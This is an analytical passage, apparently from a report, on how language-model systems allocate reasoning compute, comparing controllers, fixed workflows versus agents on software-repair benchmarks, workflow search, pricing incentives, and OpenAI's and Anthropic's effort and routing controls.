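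The closest comparison at equal token use is with ACTS, another external controller, which works to a token budget set in advance. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 5,900 tokens per problem with either controller. The test has only 30 problems, of which the model solved 17 (57%) with MetaCtrl and 11 (37%) with ACTS. Without a controller, it solved 15 and used about 10,600 tokens per problem.

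This result depends heavily on how the researchers set the rewards. They tried four other combinations of rewards and penalties, and with each the model solved between 31% and 44% of the AIME problems, fewer than it solved alone. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of task might have to repeat that tuning, which would add to the design work that self-direction was supposed to reduce.

A program can also score the reasoning as it goes. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) describes a method for maths in which a verifier evaluates each step and directs further computation towards the more promising lines of reasoning. The paper attributes the method's gains to this selection rather than to more computing overall. A verifier's score is closer to a runtime estimate than MetaCtrl's four actions are, but calculating it adds computation at every step.

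### When should an agent plan?

An agent that takes many actions has to choose before each one whether to stop and plan. Paglieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning When to Plan* that an agent should plan only if the expected improvement outweighs both the computing and the instability from replanning too often. This instability doesn't arise in the mail-sorting examples, where extra reading took time but never made the decision worse on average. If frequent replanning makes an agent abandon good plans halfway, planning before every action could be harmful even if computing were free.

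They trained agents to make a plan, carry it out and replan only when necessary. As with RaM, the result is a compiled rule, although the theory behind it involves weighing benefits against costs. The trained agents did better than agents that did not plan.

That comparison shows that planning helped, but it doesn't show whether choosing when to plan helped. An agent that planned every ten steps might have done as well. Ruling that out would require a control like the copied schedule in the STOP experiments.

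### Do stronger models allocate better?

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. The results for ROI-Reasoning come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and those for MetaCtrl come mainly from models with 7 to 32 billion. Zhai and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The exam and planning studies include newer commercial models, but not the strongest ones.

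In these studies, better problem-solvers were not reliably better at rationing their reasoning. The two DeepSeek-V4 models did substantial work on only 23% and 29% of the questions in 20-question exams, less than the 40% average for the five smaller models. In Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's tests, extended reasoning generally raised accuracy without consistently improving the plans. A large model has no great advantage when tokens are very scarce. With 512 tokens and the harder problems first, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.49 out of 3, while the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.93.

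Wen and colleagues provide some evidence on more recent models, though it concerns how well they manage another model's reasoning, not their own. They replaced their trained controller with general-purpose models that had no training for the job, and let them control the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Controller | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
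| None | 50.0% | 85.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 30.0% | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.7% | 82.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 30.0% | 78.2% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.0% | 84.6% | 38.0% |
| Trained 4-billion-parameter controller | 56.7% | 88.0% | 42.4% |

All four general-purpose models shortened the reasoning by at least a quarter on every test in the table. Their accuracy was higher in science but lower in maths, where several of them often cut the reasoning short on hard problems.

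The small controller had a similar fault before training. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it let the reasoning continue at fewer than 1% of its decision points and prompted for something more concise at 87% of them. After training, it let the reasoning continue at 77% of them.

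## Do fixed workflows match agents that choose their own steps?

A job with many steps, such as repairing a program, requires decisions about which step comes next and how long the model thinks about each one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes two designs. In a *workflow*, the developer's code sets the steps and calls a language model to carry them out. In an *agent*, the model chooses each step itself, using tools such as a file search or a command line, and sees the result before choosing the next.

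Some workflows follow a compiled control rule rather than a fixed procedure. One common kind sorts questions by difficulty, sending easy ones to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. An agent that chooses its own steps may not be doing runtime metareasoning, since it may follow habits learned in training without estimating what each step is worth.

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design and add complexity only when it measurably improves results. For many applications, one well-prepared call to a model is enough. Workflows suit well-defined tasks where consistency matters, while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps is unpredictable. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will complete a 40-step task correctly only about 45% of the time,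 compared with about 90% for a workflow of five equally reliable steps. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, especially in programming, where a failed test reveals the problem.

### A fixed pipeline against the agents of 2024

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed agents at all. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports, or issues, from Python projects on the website GitHub. Their pipeline handles every issue in the same three phases:

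1. **Finding the fault.** The model reads the issue and the names of the project's files, and picks out suspicious ones. A text-similarity search adds others. The model then sees an outline of the top three files, chooses the relevant functions, reads those in full and proposes places to edit. It does this last step four times.
2. **Repair.** The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of places, 40 in all.
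3. **Checking.** The model writes tests meant to reproduce the fault, and the pipeline keeps the best one. It runs this test and the project's existing tests on the patches, discards the patches that do worst, and submits the most common of the rest.

The table compares it with some of the open-source agents of the time. The last column divides the cost per issue by the share of issues fixed.

| System | Model | Issues fixed | Cost per issue | Cost per fix |
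|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not reported | |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 | $4.28 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 | $13.80 |

Agentless fixed more issues than any open-source agent, but it was not the cheapest. With the same model, Moatless fixed 22 fewer issues and cost $168 less over the whole benchmark, so Agentless was better value only if each additional fix was worth more than about $7.60. Several commercial systems fixed more issues than Agentless, up to 43% of the benchmark, but most of their developers disclosed neither methods nor costs.

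Much of the pipeline's success came from choices that the designers could test in advance. Showing the model an outline of each file instead of the whole file cut the cost of that step from $0.15 to $0.02, and raised the share of issues where the model could still see the correct place to edit from 54% to 58%. The pipeline also wrote 40 patches for every issue, although four per issue were enough to fix 80 issues and 40 fixed 96. A stopping rule like the ones for sampling answers might have made some of those patches unnecessary.

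Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on misusing tools, choosing badly among too many possible actions, and failing to notice mistakes, in runs that could take 30 or 40 turns or more. These are weaknesses of 2024 models. A model that made fewer such mistakes would narrow the pipeline's lead without any change to either design.

### Software repair in 2026

Agents now do far better on the same 300 issues. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that three agents, all using GPT-5.4, fixed between 56% and 57.3% of them. The newer model must account for some of the improvement over Agentless, so a fair comparison of designs has to use the same model for each.

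The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for both approaches with the same older model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 50.8% with Agentless and 53.0% with OpenHands, the successor to OpenDevin. The difference is 11 issues, which could easily be chance. The survey also lists mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent, at 82.0% with the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. Without an Agentless score for Opus 4.7, one cannot tell how much of the 31-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and Agentless comes from letting the model choose its steps.

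Recent studies tend to compare agents with other agents. All 15 systems tested on *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in interactive software, are agents. The best passed 59.0% of the tasks at $6.41 each. Finding an unknown bug requires exploring the program, and a designer would find it hard to plan that exploration in advance. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) provides indirect evidence about design. It had AI agents build other agents for SWE-bench and for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The best designs were minimal loops in which a model picks from a few tools, looks at the result and picks again.

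Giving the model more control does not always help. *Self-Programmed Execution* compares mini-SWE-agent, which has a fixed outer loop, with SPELL, a system in which the model programs its own execution. On 300 software issues, SPELL fixed 171 and mini-SWE-agent fixed 168, but mini-SWE-agent cost 15% less. On 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 44 and SPELL solved 36, but mini-SWE-agent cost 19% more. Mini-SWE-agent, whose designers settled part of its control in advance, was the better choice on both benchmarks, or at least had no clear disadvantage in accuracy.

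Designers can also add a compulsory stage to an agent. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses the fault with bug-reproduction tests and uses the diagnosis to guide the repair. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 75.7% of issues at $0.43 each, while mini-SWE-agent fixed 73.7% at $0.23, so each additional fix cost about $10. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it fixed at least eight percentage points more for an extra $0.12 per issue, or at most $1.50 per additional fix. The stage is therefore good value for hard issues but poor value for easy ones.

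Designers can also require a planning step, which can reduce the total cost. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that planning shortened the runs of stronger models, which then spent less time checking their work after editing. For one model, Nemotron-3 120B, planning cut off the longest runs and lowered the cost by about 26%.

### Searching for the best single workflow

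Agentless uses a pipeline designed by hand. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) automates the design with a search program. It represents each workflow as code that calls a language model, starting with a single call and no instructions. In each of up to 20 rounds, it selects an earlier workflow, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change a prompt or a step, and runs the new version five times on a set of validation problems. It records which changes helped and uses the record to guide later ones. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which the game programs used to choose moves, except that each position in the tree is a complete workflow.

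The goal of the search is

$$W^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{W \in \mathcal{S}} G(W, T)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible workflows, $T$ is the task and $G$ is the score. This has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's definition of a bounded-optimal program. The set of workflows is the program class, the language model that runs them is the machine, and the mix of problems is the environment. The result also depends on the machine, as it should. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the workflow that AFlow found for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but only 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini. A different workflow, found for GPT-4o-mini, scored 94.7% with it.

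AFlow only approximates the search for a bounded-optimal program. It tries a few of the endless possible workflows and estimates their quality from a small sample of problems. The sample is also unrepresentative, because AFlow selects problems whose scores varied across its first attempts. These problems help distinguish between workflows, but the workflow that does best on them may not do best on the full mix.

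$G$ measures only the quality of the answers, which is a more serious difference for anyone who pays for computing. A workflow that uses ten times as many tokens to gain a tenth of a point counts as an improvement. To find a bounded-optimal program for someone who pays for those tokens, the search would have to subtract their cost from the score.

AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 with GPT-4o-mini over six benchmarks in question answering, programming and maths. A single direct call averaged 72.8, and the best hand-designed workflow, a vote among five chains of thought, averaged 76.0. A later paper, *A²Flow* (2025), also automates the building of the component steps, and reports higher scores with 37% less resource use than leading alternatives.

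Such searches may not be worth their cost, as the break-even formula suggests. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, studied a related method and found that it recovered its cost after about 15,000 questions on two datasets but never did on the other two.

The program class can include more than workflows. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes Meta-Harness, which searches over the code that surrounds an agent, using the source code, scores and records of earlier attempts. The best program found by such a search could be one that chooses its own steps.

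### Assembling a workflow for each query

A single workflow has to serve elementary arithmetic and advanced algebra alike. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, therefore built MaAS, which assembles a workflow for each query from ready-made parts. The parts include a direct answer, a chain of thought, a debate between several copies of the model, and an exit. A small neural network reads the query and selects parts for up to four layers, stopping early if it selects the exit. Training adjusts the network to maximise

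$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\mathcal{G}; q, a) - \lambda\, C(\mathcal{G}; q)\,\big]$$

where $U$ is the quality of workflow $\mathcal{G}$'s answer to query $q$ with correct answer $a$, $C$ is its cost in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. Unlike AFlow's goal, this one subtracts the cost. The trained network is a compiled control rule.

The two methods, and a hand-designed debate that needs no search, gave these results on a set of hard maths problems with GPT-4o-mini:

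| Method | Cost of search or training | Cost of answering the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, designed by hand | none | $6.76 | 48.5% |
| AFlow: one workflow | $22.50 | $1.66 | 51.3% |
| MaAS: a workflow for each query | $3.38 | $0.42 | 51.8% |

MaAS and AFlow were about equally accurate, differing by roughly three problems in 500, but MaAS answered the test for a quarter of the cost. The comparison does not establish how much of this saving came from choosing a workflow for each query, because MaAS, unlike AFlow, also had a penalty on cost.

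Other tests of MaAS help separate the two. Removing the exit raised its cost per maths problem by 21%, and removing the penalty raised it by 49%. Even without the penalty, MaAS cost less than 40% as much as AFlow's workflow. Most of the saving over AFlow must therefore come from something else, such as the choice of parts or the limit of four layers. Measuring the benefit of choosing for each query would require a comparison with the best single workflow found under the same penalty, much as Baier and Winands needed a player that copied the average schedule of their STOP rule.

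Choosing steps for each query should help most when different queries need different programs, as in GAIA, a benchmark that mixes web searches with file reading and other tasks. MaAS scored 20.7% on GAIA. AFlow and AgentSquare, which each search for a single design, scored 8.0% and 16.3%, so MaAS's advantage over the better fixed system was about four points. A current model would probably answer many of the easier questions in these benchmarks in one call, so any workflow would have less to add.

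The candidates must also differ in what they can do. El and colleagues found that their automatically designed systems tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Even a perfect chooser gains little from choosing among such similar systems. Choosing must also take little compute, and MaAS uses a small network for it. *MetaAgent* (2025) found that designing a new system for every case cost more than designing one for each type of task, and that the case-by-case designs applied less widely.

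### Turning agent runs into reusable programs

If a developer cannot write the steps in advance, an agent can find them once and then reuse them. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) cites Voyager, an agent that stores successful behaviour in a library of skills to avoid planning the same thing again. This is compilation in the earlier sense, but the agent does part of the designer's work.

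Running a saved program can take far less computing than reasoning about each step. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that controls a robot, first by reasoning about each action and later by running programs it has written from experience. Its first success at making toast took 17 minutes of computing. Once it had a program, each attempt took about six seconds of computing, 170 times less. These times exclude the robot's movements. However, working out how to do a task can take a lot of computing. The first success at loading a car took 123 minutes of computing and 254,000 tokens of output.

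Reusing a program does not necessarily reduce quality either. In *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026), a model writes planning code for a type of visual puzzle from one example scene, and the code then solves new puzzles of that type without calling a model again. Over 15 types of puzzle with 20 test cases each, the code succeeded 99.3% of the time. The best method that started afresh on each case had GPT-6 Astra write new code, and succeeded 90.7% of the time. This is probably because the reusable code was criticized and revised before it was used, whereas writing new code for each case brings a new chance of error. Even with the cost of writing the code spread over only 20 cases, reuse gave the best combination of success and cost.

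All those test cases came from types of puzzle for which the model had already written code. A new type needs new code, and failures are hardest to catch when a new type looks like a familiar one. Suppose an agent costs $1.84 per task and a stored routine costs $0.04 to run. If half of all tasks match a routine, the average cost is $0.94. Suppose also that one match in ten is wrong because, say, a website has changed its order form. If the system detects the error and calls the agent, the average rises only to about $1.03. If it doesn't, and each wrong result does $20 of damage, the average is $1.94, which is more than the $1.84 it would cost to have the agent do every task correctly.

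Errors can also enter when the system builds its library. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) uses only runs that reached the correct final answer, but does not check the steps that led to it. A faulty step that did no harm in one case could become part of a routine and cause a failure in another case.

*Activity Frames* (2026) points out that learning from an agent's own successes yields a routine only after the agent has done the task at full cost, and only for tasks it can do. The paper proposes recording what people do on their screens, which shows how often their work repeats before any agent attempts it. That frequency largely determines whether compiling a routine is worthwhile.

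### Choosing which experiments to run

In research, the next step depends heavily on the last result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models direct experiments in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Its eight tasks are secret so that nobody can train on them. The model under test proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out on a single graphics processor (GPU), and the model reads the report before proposing another. Each run has 40 hours of GPU time.

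Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the GPU time the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the GPU time the model needed. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked through the same coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, so it reached the same results with less than half the GPU time. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied so much between tasks. The ratio for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

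This is evidence about a model's control of outside computation, not of its own reasoning. The 40-hour budget covers only the experiments, so the model can write as many tokens as it likes while deciding which ones to run.

The comparison is also with experts, who choose their experiments based on earlier results just as the model does, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a fixed list of experiments. The weaker models' results offer a hint. Older models often just varied the settings of their first working solution, and o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. But these models may also have chosen poor solutions to start from.

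The best models still control some of their computation poorly. Claude Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled an experiment except for a technical fault, so it had few chances to stop putting compute into a failing idea. Unlike the best experts, it also rarely repeated an experiment to find out how much results varied by chance. Clear feedback also matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

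More deliberation may improve the choices. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. It often predicted results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. This variant used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary one, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement. Its total cost was 53% higher.

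Whether that is worth paying depends on the price of the experiments. At Jaffe and Sherburn's rate of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours of GPU time costs $100, and using it 2.3 times as efficiently saves about $57. That is about a fifth of the $282 average total cost of a run with Opus 5.5. The experts' runs cost $9,123 each, mainly in salaries. If an experiment used a thousand GPUs for 40 hours, the same efficiency gain would save about $57,000, and even very long deliberation would cost little by comparison. TasteVal doesn't include experiments of that size, or several running at once.

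## Does competition on cost favour systems that decide for themselves?

In TasteVal, it depended on the price of an experiment whether extra deliberation was worth paying for. A buyer in a market weighs more prices than that one. A firm choosing software to answer customer emails compares whole systems on the quality of the answers, the charge for each one, the wait and the predictability of the bill. For a system it will use $n$ times, the cost per use is roughly

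$$p + \frac{D}{n} + fH + wt$$

Here $p$ is the supplier's charge, $D$ is the buyer's design and testing work, $f$ is the chance of a failure, $H$ is the harm a failure does, $t$ is the waiting time in seconds, and $w$ is the cost of each second of waiting. The amount of computing directly affects only $p$ and $t$.

By the earlier break-even formula, tuning a fixed procedure pays off for a narrow task with a very high volume, but even rare failures can cancel the saving. Suppose a tuned pipeline saves 0.8 cents per email compared with a general model. If it mishandles one more email in a thousand, at $10 per mistake, the extra failures cost one cent per email. The risk is greater when the inputs vary. A general assistant may be asked for a synonym and then a proof, and no fixed amount of computation suits both.

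### What different prices reward

Competition selects the bounded-optimal program only if the program that is worth most after costs also earns the supplier the most. In the earlier illustration, half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and a short run uses 1 unit of computing while a long run uses 10. Each unit costs the supplier 0.02. In the first pricing scheme the supplier charges 0.03 per unit, and in the second it charges a flat subscription.

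| Program | Average score | Buyer's net value, paying per unit | Supplier's profit, paid per unit | Supplier's cost under a flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| Short on easy inputs, long on hard ones | 0.85 | 0.685 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| Always long | 0.86 | 0.560 | 0.100 | 0.20 |

A supplier that charges per unit earns most from the program that leaves the buyer worst off. Competition can correct this, but only if buyers test the programs side by side, which will lead them to choose the adaptive one.

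Under a flat fee, the supplier would rather keep every run short. Moving a hard request from the long run to the short one saves the supplier 0.18 and reduces the value to the subscriber by 0.50. The move is profitable if lost subscriptions cost the supplier less than 36% of the value its subscribers lose. This is plausible because someone who gets a poor answer to a hard question may not realise it is poor.

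Some buyers will also pay for a predictable bill. The adaptive program uses about 5,500 units for a thousand requests when 50% are hard, but 8,200 when 80% are. Always using the long run is predictable but uses 10,000 units per thousand requests. A buyer who wants a predictable bill is more likely to choose the short run, or to ask the supplier for a fixed price, which gives the supplier the same reason to economise as a subscription does.

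Real prices combine these schemes. Developers who use OpenAI's models pay per token, including for reasoning they cannot see. OpenAI warns that a request can reach its token limit before any visible answer appears and still be charged for, and suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, although developers see only a summary or nothing. Both firms report how many tokens the reasoning used, but developers can't tell from that count whether fewer would have been enough.

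People who use ChatGPT directly mostly pay a flat fee. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, its Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, with larger allowances at higher prices, and some services draw on purchased credits once the allowance runs out. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the model's standard thinking time. Its stated reason was that it had observed that users preferred faster responses, but the change also fits the flat-fee incentive, because less thinking costs OpenAI less. The same update shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

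Suppliers have some reason to shorten their models' reasoning, even though per-token pricing rewards padding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) promised "lower token bills" and gave the example of a simple question about a programming command, which took about 250 tokens with GPT-5 and 50 with GPT-5.1. It also quoted an investment firm that found GPT-5.1 used about half as many tokens as leading competitors at similar or better quality. This is advertising, but it shows that suppliers expect some buyers to compare token use.

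### OpenAI's router

In August 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a *router*, a separate program that allocates computation by choosing which model answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included measured correctness, how often users switched models and which responses they preferred. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

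OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed its older model o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. This compares two reasoning models, so it doesn't show what the router added. Measuring that would require comparing the router with a fixed choice between the models it selects from.

After the launch, Fortune (2025) reported complaints of degraded performance, which many critics blamed on the router, and noted that many users had expected a single model. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Altman acknowledged the automatic switcher had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times. In the formula above, $f$ was too high. The Decoder also reported that some users suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon raised the limits on reasoning and restored manual choices alongside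 the automatic one.

For many users, though, the router had increased the amount of computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, with the router, the share using reasoning rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan. If a reasoned answer takes ten times the computing of a quick one, and messages followed the same proportions as users, computing per message would have risen by about half for free users and nearly doubled for Plus subscribers. Adapting to the input saves money compared with always reasoning, but most of these users had hardly used reasoning before, so the router added expense.

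In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. Its stated aim was to "maximize choice", and people could still select reasoning manually. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. The Decoder also reports that switching had reduced the number of daily users, which would mean that some people disliked waiting for better answers. These explanations are compatible, and no public data show how much each one mattered.

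Paying users kept the automatic option for longer. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 OpenAI had moved it into a configuration menu. In August, according to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*, automatic switches did not count towards a subscriber's allowance for manually selected reasoning, so OpenAI bore their cost. In September OpenAI removed automatic switching for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes, and gave no reason in the release notes. Subscribers on those plans who want more reasoning now have to select it manually, which uses up a limited allowance.

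By the end of October 2026, most paying users chose a thinking level with a slider, and free users had a "Think" button. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, typing "think harder" no longer changed the level on Plus and Pro, although the router had originally used such phrases as a cue. ChatGPT Business still offered an optional setting that added thinking automatically.

A slider lets users decide how much to compute, and they know most about what an answer is worth. But The Decoder argued that users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher, and the figures from before the router support this. Many people will probably leave the slider at its default level, so OpenAI will have made the decision for them at design time.

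The supplier's interests can also shape an automatic rule. OpenAI has let large organisations that pay by usage set automatic reasoning to use a smaller model that consumes no credits. The research firm SemiAnalysis saw the original router as groundwork for making money from ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and Go plans in February 2026. A supplier that depends on advertising would want to use more computation on questions that bring in revenue, which may not be the questions where computation most improves the answer.

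### Models that set their own effort

At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI announced that it planned to replace the router with a single model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in which the quick model could decide when to think, the reasoning model adjusted how long it thought, and the router still chose between them. By August 2026, one model produced both quick and deep answers for Plus and Pro users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that moving to a higher level should no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone.

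Anthropic's models are a clearer example of the change. Developers used to set a token budget for Claude's reasoning, from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens in the version that the software company Docker describes. Newer models support only *adaptive thinking*, in which, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, and can also think between uses of a tool. The developer picks one of five effort levels. At "low", Claude skips thinking on simple tasks; at "high", the default, it almost always thinks; and at "max", there is no constraint on how deeply it thinks. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message also discourages thinking on that turn.

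The effort level is only soft guidance. The only hard limit is a cap on the total output of each request, including both reasoning and answer, and a task that uses tools may involve many requests. A developer with a strict budget therefore has less control over the bill than the old token budget was meant to give. If Claude reaches the cap while still thinking, Anthropic suggests raising the cap or lowering the effort, depending on whether the request needed the reasoning.

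Changing the effort level adds a cost. Anthropic can store the parts of a prompt that recur between requests, so the model doesn't have to process them again. In its example, the second request read 3,546 tokens from this store. When the third request, of the same kind, used a different effort level, the system had to process and store all 3,546 again. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping one level throughout a conversation and using the wording of the prompt to steer individual turns. A controller that kept adjusting the level could lose much of what it saved, even if it chose the best level each time.

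OpenAI's service for developers works in much the same way. The developer sets an effort level, and within that level the model uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks and more on complex ones. OpenAI recommends no reasoning for voice, fast information retrieval and classification. This is narrow, high-volume work, for which a fixed setting should be good enough. (Its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't support the no-reasoning setting, so a developer who wants it has to use another model.) For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI advises starting at medium and raising the effort if the improvement is "worth the added time and tokens". This is the value-of-computation test, but the developer applies it once, to a whole class of requests.

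There is less evidence on quality. At high effort, GPT-5.1 fixed 76.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.8% for GPT-5, but it did worse on a test of retail customer service, scoring 77.9% against 81.1%. OpenAI had overhauled how it trained GPT-5.1 to think, and the two models may differ in other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of varying the effort. Anthropic recommends adaptive thinking for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, but doesn't report a test against a fixed budget. It tells developers to compare token use, speed and answer quality on a sample of their own traffic. A developer could use such a test to find out whether varying the effort improves answers on that traffic, if it included a fixed setting with the same average number of tokens.

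### Compiled rules or runtime estimates?

The firms write that their models "decide", "weigh" and "judge", but this doesn't establish that the models use runtime metareasoning. These words describe what the system achieves, and a compiled control rule could achieve the same.

| Design | Most likely classification | What public information leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, set by the developer | Close to a fixed procedure, though answers vary in length | Little |
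| GPT-5 router | Compiled control rule | Whether it predicts the gain from reasoning, and whether the cost of computing enters its training |
| Smaller model after a usage limit | Compiled control rule based on past use, not on the question | How OpenAI sets the limits |
| ChatGPT's thinking slider | A person chooses the level; a compiled rule probably varies the reasoning within it | How much the reasoning varies at each level |
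| Claude's adaptive thinking and OpenAI's effort levels | Compiled control rule, learned in training | Whether the model also estimates the value of more thinking as it works |

The router maps features of a conversation to a model. OpenAI continually retrains it, which updates the mapping but does not make the router reason about each question. Since measured correctness is one of its training signals, the router may predict how much the slower model would improve a particular answer. OpenAI's incomplete list of these signals does not include the price of computing.

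Models that set their own effort most likely learn how to do so in training. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.1's shorter reasoning to a change in training, and the machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, treats low, medium and high effort as modes that models learn. A reasoning model could still do some metareasoning in its reasoning text, for instance by noting that a problem looks routine and stopping there. Claude's customers see at most a summary of that text, so they cannot easily check whether this happens.

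Even an explicit note of that kind would be a partial estimate. The developer's effort setting indicates roughly how freely the model should use tokens, but not the value of a correct answer or the cost of a second's delay. A firm that would lose $10,000 from a wrong answer and one that would lose a cent can send the same question at the same effort level.

### Adaptation, metareasoning and autonomy

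Three claims are easily confused here: that competition on cost favours adapting computation to the input, that it favours runtime metareasoning, and that it favours systems that act in the world without approval.

The commercial record moderately supports adaptation. OpenAI and Anthropic both now sell reasoning models that vary their own token use, and Anthropic has dropped the explicit budget from its newer ones. OpenAI's retreat from routing is consistent with this, because it withdrew an automatic switch between levels and kept the variation within them. Variation within a model needs no separate program, avoids the abrupt change of tone, and spares OpenAI from paying for upgrades that the user never requested. Still, two suppliers are a small sample, and both changed their models at the same time as their controls. Adaptation also matters only in the middle range of computing prices.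 For the owner of a free service, the price may be above that range, and the owner would then do best to give every user the short run.

There is almost no evidence on runtime metareasoning. No public document from either firm establishes that a product estimates the value of further computation and weighs it against a price. Where the two are weighed, a person does it, either a developer choosing an effort level or a subscriber moving a slider. Competition may yet reward models that weigh the two themselves, especially on long tasks where a person can't supervise each step, but success with learned effort settings is not evidence that it will.

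Gwern's economic argument for autonomy rests on a different cost, the time of the person who would otherwise approve each action. If an employee who costs $40 an hour takes 30 seconds to check a proposed step, the check costs 33 cents, more than the 23 cents it cost to run mini-SWE-agent on a whole software issue. The gap widens as tokens get cheaper, because the employee's wages don't fall with them.

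OpenAI's products show some demand for fewer approvals. In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to health data so that ChatGPT can use the data without asking each time. More than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen this setting. The same month, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on a cloud computer of their own, and offered them first on its more expensive plans. Buyers of such a service may well be using more computing to save their own time, so autonomy can spread without any pressure to compute less.

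OpenAI's ChatGPT agent for longer tasks also still needs the user's approval before it completes a payment or a reservation on a website. At 33 cents a check, approval is worth having if it prevents a $20 mistake more than about once in 60 actions. The same calculation applies to a fixed workflow and to an agent that sets its own reasoning effort perfectly.
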